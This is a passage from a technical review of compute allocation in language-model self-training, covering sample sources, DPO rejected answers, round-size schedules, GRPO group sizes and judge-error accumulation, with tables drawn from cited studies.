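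The discussion so far has assumed that every sample takes the same amount of compute. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) also consider which model should generate the samples. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model one third the size can write three answers with the compute the larger model needs for one of the same length. The smaller model produces more correct answers per unit of compute whenever its success rate is more than a third of the larger model's.

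On hard prompts, the smaller model may be less cost-effective than the larger one. For example, if the larger model succeeds 2% of the time and the smaller one 0.5%, a correct answer takes an average of 50 samples from the larger model or 200 from the smaller. If each small-model sample costs a third as much, those 200 cost the same as about 67 from the larger model.

Bansal and colleagues compared Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on the training problems from MATH and GSM8K. The low budget allowed three samples per problem from the smaller model or one from the larger, and the high budget allowed 30 samples or 10. The table shows the smaller model's advantage.

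| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11 points | +6 points | +8 points | +1 point |
| Distinct correct solutions per problem | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

The smaller model also reached the right answer through faulty reasoning more often, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. People read only 50 solutions per model to get these figures, though an automatic check of 500 showed a similar pattern.

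Training on the smaller model's solutions still gave better results. On MATH, the relative gain in accuracy was about 6% for a separate 7-billion-weight model, 2% to 4% for the 9-billion-weight model and 4% to 6% for the 27-billion-weight model. The 27-billion-weight model therefore did better with the smaller model's solutions than with its own. Because the accuracies were below 50%, these gains amount to less than three percentage points. Models trained on the smaller model's solutions were no more prone to faulty reasoning than those trained on the larger model's.

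A test with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave larger differences. For the price of one Pro sample per problem, the researchers could draw 35 from Flash, which raised coverage from 61.1% to 81%. Models trained on the Flash solutions were 11% to 32% more accurate, in relative terms, than those trained on the Pro solutions. Even five Flash samples per problem, at about a seventh of the price, did better than one from Pro. But limiting Pro to one sample per problem put it at a disadvantage, because a second sample would have added more coverage than any later one.

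The cheaper models' advantage depends on having more samples and a way to filter them. With equal numbers of samples, the larger Gemma model's solutions were better for training. They were also slightly better at equal compute when there was no answer key, whether the researchers used a language model as the judge or kept every solution. Flash kept its lead over Pro without a key, but when nothing was filtered out, two of the three trained models did better with five Flash samples per problem than with 35. In programming, the results at the high budget were mixed. Both Gemma models had about the same coverage at that budget, so the smaller one had lost its main advantage.

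### Small models as a source of wrong answers

Some training methods need wrong answers as well as right ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers often take the rejected answers from the model they are training, on the theory that it should learn from its own mistakes. Generating those answers takes more compute as the model grows.

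In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 72 billion weights and changed only the source of the rejected answers. In programming, smaller models needed 2 to 108 times less compute to generate these answers. Rejected answers from the smaller model also gave better results than the trained model's own wrong answers in all 18 combinations of a trained model and a smaller source. A 14-billion-weight model scored 3.1 points higher in programming and 1.9 points higher in mathematics with rejected answers from a 3-billion-weight model than with its own.

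Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes are often too similar to the correct answer to offer much contrast. Two experiments support this. As the researchers replaced more of the 14-billion-weight model's own rejected answers with those of a 1-billion-weight model, the larger model's programming score rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. When they chose among several wrong answers from the same source, those to which the trained model assigned lower probability worked better. The answers still had to resemble code, since meaningless text of the same length added little.

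A weak model has an advantage in generating rejected answers because it fails more often and so wastes fewer samples. But the accepted answers in the programming experiments came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and a developer without such a source would still have to pay for correct answers to hard prompts.

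## How many rounds to run and how large to make each

Splitting a fixed budget into more rounds makes each round smaller, but it lets the developer draw later samples from an improved model instead of drawing them all from the same one. If training on other prompts raises a model's success rate on a hard prompt from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the developer needs a tenth as many samples for the same chance of a correct answer.

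In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), Sick, Hoyer and colleagues varied the number and size of rounds separately. They gave Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, only topic names and trained it on questions and answers it wrote itself. Seven rounds of 57 questions raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 37.5% to 43.8%. Three rounds of 285 questions raised it to 43.1%. The difference is within the variation between training runs, so the seven smaller rounds did equally well with 399 questions instead of 855.

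### A case with an exact solution

In *Spend Wisely*, Yang and colleagues solve the allocation problem for a toy model that outputs a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and fixed variance σ². The ideal mean is zero. The judge accepts a number x with probability exp(−x²/(2κ²)), so a smaller κ means a stricter judge. After each round, the developer replaces θ with the average of the accepted numbers.

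Let g = 1 + σ²/κ². Because the judge favours numbers near zero, the accepted ones have mean θ/g and variance σ²/g. A round with n accepted samples therefore divides the distance to the target by g and adds noise with variance σ²/(gn). The next round divides this noise by g as well, which divides its variance by g². After T rounds, numbered from 0 to T − 1, the final θ has mean θ₀/g^T and variance

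σ² × the sum over t of 1/(n_t g^(2(T−t)−1)).

The distance depends only on the number of rounds, and adding samples reduces only the noise. A sample does more good in a late round, because later rounds would have damped most of the early noise anyway. To minimise a sum of terms a_t/n_t with a fixed total of samples, each n_t should be proportional to √a_t. Here a_t grows by a factor of g² per round, so the best round size grows as

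n_t ∝ (1 + σ²/κ²)^t.

Each round should thus be larger than the last by the same factor by which a round shrinks the distance.

With σ² = κ² = 1, that factor is 2. The table divides 1,500 accepted samples over four rounds and shows how much of each round's noise variance remains at the end.

| Round | Accepted, doubling | Noise left | Accepted, equal | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.00008 | 375 | 0.00002 |
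| 2 | 200 | 0.00016 | 375 | 0.00008 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.00031 | 375 | 0.00033 |
| 4 | 800 | 0.00063 | 375 | 0.00133 |
| Total | 1,500 | 0.00117 | 1,500 | 0.00177 |

A single round of 1,500 leaves a variance of only 0.00033, but it halves the initial distance, whereas four doubling rounds divide it by 16. If θ starts at 1, the expected squared error is about 0.25 after the single round and 0.005 after the four.

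Yang and colleagues take the number of rounds as given, but their formula also shows the effect of changing it. The example here again uses 1,500 accepted samples and starts at θ = 1.

| Rounds | Squared distance left | Squared error, equal rounds | Squared error, doubling rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2503 | 0.2503 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0633 | 0.0633 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 | 0.0015 |
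| 8 | 0.00002 | 0.0036 | 0.0013 |

For the first few rounds, the distance dominates and the schedule hardly matters. With equal rounds, results are best at six rounds and then get worse, because each added round leaves fewer samples for the last one. If each round is instead twice as large as the one before, the last round always gets at least half of the samples, so the noise never exceeds 0.00133 however many rounds there are. The number of rounds still has a practical limit, because with eight rounds the first has only about six samples.

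The growth factor doesn't have to be exact. With six rounds, multiplying the round size by 1.5 each time instead of 2 raises the noise by 13%, and tripling it raises the noise by 27%. Quadrupling it is as noisy as keeping all rounds the same size. The right factor depends on how much of the distance each round removes. If the judge is so lenient that a round removes only a tenth of the distance, each round should be about a tenth larger than the one before.

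The toy model counts only accepted samples and ignores the compute used for generation. Including that compute strengthens the case for small early rounds, because the judge rejects most of a poor model's samples. In the example, a model at θ = 4 generates about 77 samples for each one the judge accepts, compared with fewer than two at θ = 1.

### The general theorems

Yang and colleagues also prove results for a wide class of models, with generation costs included. These results assume that the developer takes one gradient step per round, which changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the average loss on the accepted samples.

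If every round has n₀ accepted samples, the final reward falls short of the best possible by at least c/√n₀ with probability at least 1/4, no matter how many rounds are run, where c is a constant. If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the shortfall can become arbitrarily small, with probability close to 1 when the rounds are large.

The result against constant rounds doesn't justify the paper's summary that constant schedules fail to converge "with high probability", because it only guarantees a probability of at least 1/4. The bound also shrinks as 1/√n₀, so a developer with large constant rounds may lose very little. Even that rate looks too pessimistic, since the shortfall due to noise shrinks much faster, as 1/n₀, in the toy model that Yang and colleagues present as a special case.

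Another theorem shows that if round size grows exponentially at a suitable rate, getting within ε of the best reward takes a total budget of at most about 1/ε². If round size instead grows as t^α, where t is the round number, the hardest problems take at least about 1/ε^(2+2/α), which is 1/ε⁴ for linear growth. With this scaling, halving ε takes four times the budget with exponential growth and sixteen times with linear growth. This is a worst-case comparison for very small ε, and the suitable exponential rate depends on constants that nobody knows for a language model.

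The theorems also assume that training can always reduce the loss further until it reaches zero. Their extension to an imperfect judge covers only errors that average out.

### Would a smaller learning rate do the same work?

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is fixed in the theorems, so the noise in constant-sized rounds never disappears. Lowering the rate over time is a standard way to average out such noise, so it could be an alternative to growing the rounds.

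In the toy model it is. Suppose the developer moves θ only a fraction η of the way to the new average. With σ² = κ² = 1, an expected squared error of e becomes

(1 − η/2)²e + η²/(2n)

after the next round. Fifteen rounds of 100 samples with full steps (η = 1) leave an error of about 0.0067. If the developer takes full steps for four rounds and then lowers η gradually from about 0.7 to 0.15, the error falls to 0.0016. Six doubling rounds with the same 1,500 samples reach 0.0015.

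Making each round larger than the last is therefore one way to control noise, but keeping the size constant and lowering the learning rate over time can work about as well. Growing rounds have less fixed overhead, since they take six updates instead of fifteen.

Averaging the weights of successive models has a similar effect. Sick and colleagues used a running average of recent versions of the model as the teacher for each update. With seven rounds of equal size, MMLU accuracy reached 47.7% with this average, compared with 38.1% when the teacher was the latest version. The average protects the teacher from a bad batch, which may matter more when a model learns from its own questions than when it has an answer key.

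### The test on Llama-3-8B

Yang and colleagues tested schedules on Meta's 8-billion-weight model, Llama-3-8B. They generated grade-school word problems from templates, some at a standard difficulty and others with one or two extra clauses, and kept only solutions with the right final answer. The table gives round sizes in batches of 256 accepted solutions and accuracy in percent.

| Schedule | Batches per round | Standard | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
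|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Constant | 10 | 60.3 | 38.5 | 16.9 |
| Constant | 30 | 60.2 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Constant | 100 | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Linear | 3, 6, 9, … | 62.5 | 38.9 | 17.0 |
| Linear | 10, 20, 30, … | 62.0 | 39.9 | 17.3 |
| Linear | 30, 60, 90, … | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, … | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

The exponential schedule did best at every difficulty. It beat the best alternative by 5.6 points on problems with one extra clause, but by only about 1.5 points on the other two sets. Yang and colleagues chose this schedule after comparing several exponential ones, some of which had abrupt changes in accuracy. That selection gives it an advantage in the comparison, although they also tried three versions of each of the other schedules.

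The experiment doesn't test the mechanism in the theorems. The theorems assume one step per round, averaged over all the round's samples, so a larger round means a less noisy step. In the experiment, the researchers took one step for every 256 solutions at a constant learning rate. A larger round therefore meant more steps before the model generated new data, and each step was as noisy as in a smaller round.

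The schedules also differ in their number of rounds. Over roughly 1,000 training steps, the smallest constant schedule had about 100 rounds, the largest constant schedule ten, the steepest linear schedule eight and the exponential schedule seven. The three schedules with the fewest rounds performed best on the standard problems, so some of the apparent benefit of growing the rounds may come from having fewer, larger ones. A constant schedule with seven rounds of about 150 batches would have been a fairer comparison.

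In a second experiment, on removing noise from images, the exponential schedule performed best at one noise level and slightly worse than the best linear schedule at the other. The evidence for avoiding many small rounds of constant size is reasonably good, but the evidence for exponential over linear growth is weaker.

### When further rounds stop helping

Gains from self-training usually slow down after a few rounds. Qi, Baby and colleagues (*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. The model judged its own answers, and the researchers used the same puzzles in every round. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after the first round, 43.3% after the second and 44.1% after the third. The last two figures are each the best result from four settings of the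 judge's strictness, so they probably overstate the later gains.

In Strozzi (2026), *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, gains shrank over successive rounds in four independent training runs, even though the setup removed two possible causes, inexact checking and repeated tasks. A model with 4 billion weights saw two examples of a text edit, such as changing a date's format, and had to write a short program to perform it. An interpreter checked the programs exactly on further examples, and every round used new tasks.

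| Experiment | Measure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Accuracy | 9.7, then 2.6, then 0.8 |
| Strozzi, easier tasks | Coverage with 8 samples | 7.2, then 1.9 |
| Strozzi, harder tasks | Coverage with 8 samples | 5.1, then 2.8 |
| Sick and colleagues | Accuracy on MMLU | 5.6 by round 3, then 4.6 by round 7, then −1.5 by round 12 |

Sick and colleagues also had the model write new questions in every round and removed duplicates of earlier ones. Accuracy was 46.2% after both 12 and 20 rounds, a little below the 47.7% after seven. Larger rounds didn't help much either. With seven rounds, accuracy was 47.2% at 171 questions per round, 47.7% at 285 and 46.9% at 570.

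Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a simple description of such curves. They attribute improvement to the gap between a model's ordinary answers and the answers it selects after scoring several of its own. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v its uncertainty about the selected ones, so that lower is better. The gap is G = U_s − U_v. In their model, both quantities fall at rates proportional to kG − b:

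dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b), with α > β.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). The gap therefore shrinks exponentially, at rate k(α − β), until it reaches b/k and improvement stops. By then U_s has fallen by

α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k),

where G₀ is the initial gap. As the model learns to write directly the answers it would have selected, selection has less to offer. A model with a larger initial gap has more to gain.

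Exponential curves fitted Sun and colleagues' results over ten training epochs well, with R² above 0.9 for the model they examined most closely. But many curves that flatten out look exponential over ten points, so the close fit is only limited support for their equations. They also assumed the equations instead of deriving them from how networks learn. A model can become more certain of its answers without becoming more accurate, but accuracy did rise in their experiments. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, improved from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH training problems.

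If scores approach a limit exponentially and rounds are equally effective, each gain is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous one. After a round that gains x points, all future rounds together will gain xρ/(1 − ρ), which is useful for deciding when to stop. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ρ was about 0.3, so only about 0.3 points remained to be gained after the third round. For Strozzi's tasks, the same calculation gives about 0.7 remaining points on the easier set and 3.4 on the harder one, though two gains are very little data for an estimate.

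Doubling the size of each round is risky near the end. The fourth round uses more of the budget than the first three combined, and by then there may be little left to gain. A developer can limit the waste by first generating a small part of the next round's data and training on it.

### Reused prompts

A training loop can stall because it has run out of useful prompts. As the model improves, it reliably solves most of the prompts, and those it still can't solve produce no accepted answers. The remedy is to add new prompts that the model sometimes solves.

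Qi and colleagues' results suggest that reusing puzzles wasn't their main problem. After a first round on puzzles with two or three people, they ran the second round either on the same puzzles or on new ones with four or five people. Averaged over the four strictness settings, accuracy was 42.2% with the old puzzles and 43.0% with the new ones. The difference is small, even though the test included puzzles with four to eight people. It may be larger with more rounds or fewer prompts.

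### Loss of diversity

Strozzi's model had new tasks and an exact judge, but its answers became less varied. On the easier tasks, two rounds of training raised the share solved with eight samples from 46.0% to 53.0% but lowered the share solved with 64 samples from 68.0% to 61.5%. On the harder tasks, the share rose from 38.0% to 46.0% with eight samples and fell from 57.5% to 52.5% with 64. In all four training runs, the starting model solved more tasks with 64 samples than the trained model did.

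Training had made some rare solutions common and others even rarer. In the next round, drawing many samples per prompt from the trained model would therefore solve fewer tasks than drawing them from the original model. Counting distinct solutions in the training data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because that count rose from 2.79 to 4.05 per solved task while coverage with 64 samples fell.

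A model can lose diversity by chance. Suppose the developer keeps m correct answers to each prompt, and the next model reproduces their mix of methods exactly. The model then stops using any method missing from those m answers. On average, the chance that two correct answers use different methods is multiplied by 1 − 1/m each round. After five rounds, 24% of the original diversity is left if m = 4 and 88% if m = 40. Real models also learn methods from other prompts, so they should lose diversity more slowly, but the calculation supports keeping more answers per prompt when there are many rounds.

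Self-training doesn't always have this effect. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, coverage with 32 samples only rose from 78.0% to 78.8% after three rounds. The training mainly made the model more likely to solve puzzles on the first attempt. Qi and colleagues used DPO, while Strozzi trained only on correct answers, but this may not explain the different results because the tasks and models also differed.

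### Judge errors over several rounds

Judge errors behave differently over many rounds than in the single-round calculation of false positives. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 45% contain ordinary mistakes and 5% contain a flaw that the judge never detects. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of those with ordinary mistakes and all those with the undetected flaw. If each new model reproduces the mix of accepted answers, the shares change as follows.

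| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 5 | 85% | 0% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% |

Repeated selection removes ordinary mistakes because each round multiplies their ratio to correct answers by 0.2/0.9. But each round also multiplies the ratio of answers with the hidden flaw to correct answers by 1/0.9. Accuracy therefore peaks after three rounds and then falls, however large the rounds are, while the judge's score keeps improving. Zhang's stricter filter, described earlier, likewise showed an advantage after five rounds but not after one.

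In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the model judged its own answers, and its errors were clearly a major limit. When they replaced its judgements in the second round with the true answers, accuracy on the same puzzles reached 53.2% rather than 43.3%. The model did make fewer judging errors after one round of training. In a test on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the original model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. The trained model accepted 31 and 9, so it still rejected more than a third of the correct answers.

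Sick and colleagues' filter can pass consistent errors, the weakness noted in the table's last column, because it tests whether the model gives the same answer in a fresh attempt and again after rephrasing the question. Their training method reduces the damage because it gives the generated answer to the teacher as a hint instead of training the model to imitate it. With the filters off and 75% of the answers replaced by wrong ones, the model still finished 3.3 points above its starting accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left it 4.4 points below.

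When more rounds stop helping, it may be better to use the budget for feedback than for more samples. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that no longer improved with further reinforcement learning against an answer key. They trained a judge to find errors without seeing the solution by having it imitate a copy of itself that could see the solution. The model then practised revising its answers using the judge's comments, with rewards still based on the answer key. Its accuracy on first attempts, without comments, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard math problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest.

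Most of this gain didn't depend on the better judge. Over both sets of problems, this training raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 31.2%, compared with 29.8% when the model practised with its own untrained comments. Learning to revise mistakes apparently improved the model in a way that further rounds of plain sampling and selection hadn't.

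## Setting all three together in reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning replaces a few large rounds with hundreds or thousands of small updates. For a single run, the developer has to choose the number of samples per prompt, prompts per step and steps. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt.

### One step of GRPO

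A step starts with P prompts from the bank, and the current model writes n answers to each. The judge gives every answer a reward r, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

a = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its own group of n answers. If two of eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to its score. A limit on how much one update can change a token's probability keeps a single lucky answer from having too much influence. The updated model then answers the next P prompts.

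If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero. The table uses the earlier formula, 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that a group is mixed and therefore useful.

| Success rate p | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
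| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |

These figures alone don't justify large groups. With 512 samples for prompts with p = 0.01, a developer can generate one group of 512, which is almost certainly useful, or 64 groups of eight, of which about five are useful. Splitting the samples into 256 pairs also gives about five useful groups. If only the number of useful groups mattered, two samples per prompt would be enough.

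Larger groups strengthen the updates from hard prompts relative to easy ones. Suppose a share s of the answers in a group is right. If each prompt had its own separate weights, the update would raise the log-odds of a right answer in proportion to √(s(1 − s)). With n = 8, √(s(1 − s)) averages 0.46 for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 0.026 for one with p = 0.01, so the hard prompt's update is about an eighteenth the size of the easy prompt's. With n = 512, the averages are 0.50 and 0.097, and the ratio is about a fifth. Adding more prompts to each step doesn't change this ratio.

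### The IsoCompute experiments

Cheng and colleagues measured which split works best, using about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Their budget, as given earlier, is C = P × n × M, with M update steps of P prompts each. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of math problems, sorted by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set had 6,000 problems with success rates between 30% and 60%. The hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once. For each set, the researchers kept 300 other problems out of training for validation, which means testing the model as it trains. They tried values of P from 32 to 1,024 and n from 8 to 2,048, with at most 65,536 samples per step on the easy set and 16,384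 on the hard set.

To find the best n for each budget, they held P fixed and tracked validation reward as each run used more samples. They kept only the points where a run's reward reached a new high, because the other checkpoints used more samples without improving on the best reward so far. For each n, they fitted an S-shaped curve to these points. The highest curve at a given budget shows the best achievable reward, and its n is the best n for that budget. They then fitted another S-shaped curve to the best n as a function of C, with both on logarithmic scales.

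The best group size n rose with the budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved the model faster at first, but large groups kept improving it for longer. With 32 prompts per step, the best n on the easy set levelled off at 512, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, it levelled off at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with a worse reward than smaller groups.

Hard problems favour smaller groups, even though rare successes take more samples to find. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many samples on problems the model still can't solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where it has begun to succeed. The easy and hard sets also differed in training setup, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. On the easy set, the researchers added penalties that kept the model from drifting too far or becoming too uniform in its answers.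 They removed these on the hard set because they made training unstable. The hard set also had a smaller limit on samples per step.

The best n also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts and the share it solved in all four. A larger n mainly raised the share solved in all four attempts on the easy set and the share solved at least once on the hard set. For problems that the original model had failed 128 times in a row, the share solved in all four attempts peaked at n = 64, while the share solved at least once kept rising with larger n.

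### How much each number matters

The number of prompts per step mattered much less than the number of samples per prompt on the easy set, and only somewhat less on the hard set.

| Problem set | Change in validation reward from varying n | Change from varying P |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Hard | 3.1% | 2.2% |

Part of the difference may come from the ranges. At 32 prompts per step, the limits allowed n to double eight times on the easy set and six times on the hard set, while P could double at most five times. If the figures cover these full ranges, each doubling of n gave about 1.2% on the easy set and 0.5% on the hard set, while each doubling of P gave about 0.4% on both. So the advice to concentrate on n is well supported for easy problems but only weakly for hard ones.

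Cheng and colleagues recommend setting n according to the budget, choosing the smallest P that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for more steps. Hard problems need a larger minimum P. When they varied all three together, the best n again rose with C and levelled off, and several values of P gave similar results.

Many developers face a different constraint, because their hardware runs best with a certain number of samples per step. Raising n then means lowering P. On the easy set, with 8,192 samples per step, more prompts worked better in short runs and more samples per prompt in long ones. The hard set showed no such steady pattern. In the middle of a long run, increasing P again could work better, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the risk of overfitting the few problems the model has started to solve.

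### Interference between problems

A simple theory predicts that larger groups shouldn't help at all. Suppose there is only one problem, and the model's possible answers are the arms of a bandit, the standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines. Each answer has its own adjustable weight. In this case, Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on how far the model remains from the best possible performance after M steps:

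A/(nM) + B/M,

where A reflects the noise in the updates and B, which is much smaller, doesn't depend on noise. With one problem, M = C/n, so the bound becomes

(A + Bn)/C.

The bound only gets worse as n, the number of samples per step, rises. If A is 100 times B, going from 8 samples per step to 100 nearly doubles the bound. The increase is slight when n is small, but the theory still gives no reason to prefer larger groups over more steps.

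Cheng and colleagues argue that the theory fails because a real model uses the same weights for every problem. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, which they call interference. They compared groups of 8 and 128 with the same total number of samples. On the easy set, the model solved every problem at least 30% of the time before training, but afterwards it almost never solved some of them. Groups of 8 pushed success rates towards the extremes, while groups of 128 raised them more evenly across problems. On the hard set, groups of 128 left fewer problems completely unsolved, while groups of 8 made the model more reliable on a smaller number of problems.

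Interference was strong in another experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became much worse at easier problems after training only on problems that it had failed 128 times before training. Replacing half of the training problems with easy ones prevented most of this damage but slightly worsened results on the hard problems. Adding very easy problems as well didn't help.

Interference alone doesn't explain why n matters more than P. More prompts per step should also spread the update over more problems, but P had little effect on the easy set. The scoring rule may explain the difference. As the earlier calculation shows, larger groups give hard prompts a greater share of each update, which should help protect them from interference by easier prompts. A larger P doesn't increase that share. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

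Cheng and colleagues tested whether larger groups help because they give a more accurate average to compare each answer with. In one run, the model wrote 256 answers per prompt, and the researchers used all of them to calculate the advantages but trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64 and worse than training on all 256, so the more accurate average contributed little. They conclude that the gain comes from exploring more answers. However, training on four times as many answers also makes each update less noisy, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

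### What the curves leave out

The best n is not always 512. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger groups also did better at high budgets, but on the easy problems validation reward levelled off or fell at n = 128. The same general trend appeared with two other reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and CISPO. Models trained with larger groups also scored higher on AIME 2024, a competition outside the training data.

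All the experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights and rewards of either 0 or 1. A much larger model would solve more of the problems at the start, and its budget might be thousands of times larger. The curves don't show whether the best n would then stay in the hundreds. Graded rewards would also change the calculation, because answers that are all partly right can still earn different rewards for the model to learn from. If the judge has exploitable errors, larger groups are more likely to include an answer that exploits them.

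Models near the best achievable reward tended to write longer answers, so samples late in a run take more compute than early ones. Sample counts don't reflect this difference or the fixed delay of each update. A long delay favours larger groups over more steps, as does hardware that generates large batches efficiently.

The learning rate may matter more than any of these. Cheng and colleagues set it in proportion to the square root of the number of samples per step, after finding that this worked better than keeping it constant or raising it in direct proportion. They held it constant within each run after the first few steps. A falling learning rate might let small groups keep improving for longer, as it did for small rounds in the earlier toy model. But noise can't fully explain why small groups plateau early, because a larger P would also reduce the noise.

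### Longer runs or wider groups

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested large groups on a model that had nearly stopped improving. Nvidia's ProRL project had trained this model, which has 1.5 billion weights, for 3,000 steps on math, programming, science, instruction-following and puzzles. The paper compared two ways of continuing the training. One run kept ProRL's settings of 16 samples for each of 512 prompts. The other, called BroRL, used 512 samples for each of 128 prompts. Both runs kept only useful groups, as DAPO does.

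| Further training | Samples generated | Hours | Math | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 225 steps | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL, 535 steps | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 107 steps | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| BroRL, 191 steps | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

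ProRL's math score rose slightly and then stayed flat, its puzzle score rose and then fell, and its programming score was still rising. BroRL improved on all three. ProRL at 535 steps and BroRL at 107 make the fairest comparison because they used similar numbers of samples. BroRL scored 0.6 points higher in math and programming and 1.3 points higher on puzzles, even though it trained on a twentieth as many groups.

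These gains are small. When Liu, Lu and colleagues compared the two methods after about 140 hours each, using more than 10,000 test problems, BroRL's average success rate was a third of a percentage point higher. The difference was statistically significant, but the test measured variation between problems, so it doesn't show that another pair of training runs would give the same result. Group size also wasn't the only change. Each BroRL step used eight times as many samples for training as a ProRL step, and the researchers raised the learning rate by a factor of about 2.8 to match. They tried only two group sizes, so we don't know whether 64 or 128 samples per prompt would have worked just as well.

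Raising the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 512 increased the share of samples in useful groups from 41% to 62%. That increase is modest for groups 32 times as large, which suggests that the model almost always or almost never solved many of the remaining prompts. Generation also sped up from 36.5 to 72.4 samples per second, because the hardware could process many answers to the same prompt together. Over the whole run, including training, BroRL processed about 47% more samples per hour.

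Liu, Lu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for large groups. An update makes the right answers in the group more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because probabilities have to add up to one, it also changes the probability of answers the model didn't write, so a right answer missing from the group can lose probability. The strength of this effect depends on p²(1 − p)^n, summed over the possible answers, where p is now the probability of one particular answer. For an answer with p = 0.01, 85% of the effect remains with 16 samples, but only 0.6% remains with 512.

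That is an argument for larger groups in a single step, but it doesn't show that one step with 512 samples is better than 32 steps with 16 each, which is the choice a developer with a fixed budget has to make. The simulation that accompanies the theory doesn't make this comparison either. It ran for 1,000 steps at every group size, so runs with the largest groups used 12,800 times as many samples as runs with the smallest.

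### Generating many answers and training on a few

In the methods described so far, every sample in a useful group also goes into the update. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, separate the number of samples generated from the number used for training, because hardware handles generation and training differently. A chip can generate many answers at once, and in their test with a 3-billion-weight model, generating 512 together instead of eight reduced the time per token by a factor of 21. Updates need far more memory, and on the same chips they ran out of it above 32 answers per chip. The researchers then had to process the batch in pieces, which slowed training considerably.

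The PODS method generates n answers to each prompt but trains on only m of them. It picks the m answers whose rewards vary the most. With right-or-wrong rewards, it takes half from the right answers and half from the wrong ones, or as close to that as possible. If three of 64 answers are right and m is 16, it keeps the three right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. It then calculates advantages using only these 16.

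This also makes rare successes count for more. The push towards right answers, √(s(1 − s)), is 0.21 with 3 right answers out of 64 and 0.39 with 3 out of 16. A random selection of 16 would usually contain one right answer or none. This may be why choosing answers by reward helped here, while the random selection in Cheng and colleagues' experiment didn't. Xu and colleagues also found that keeping only the highest-scoring answers can make training significantly worse, since the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

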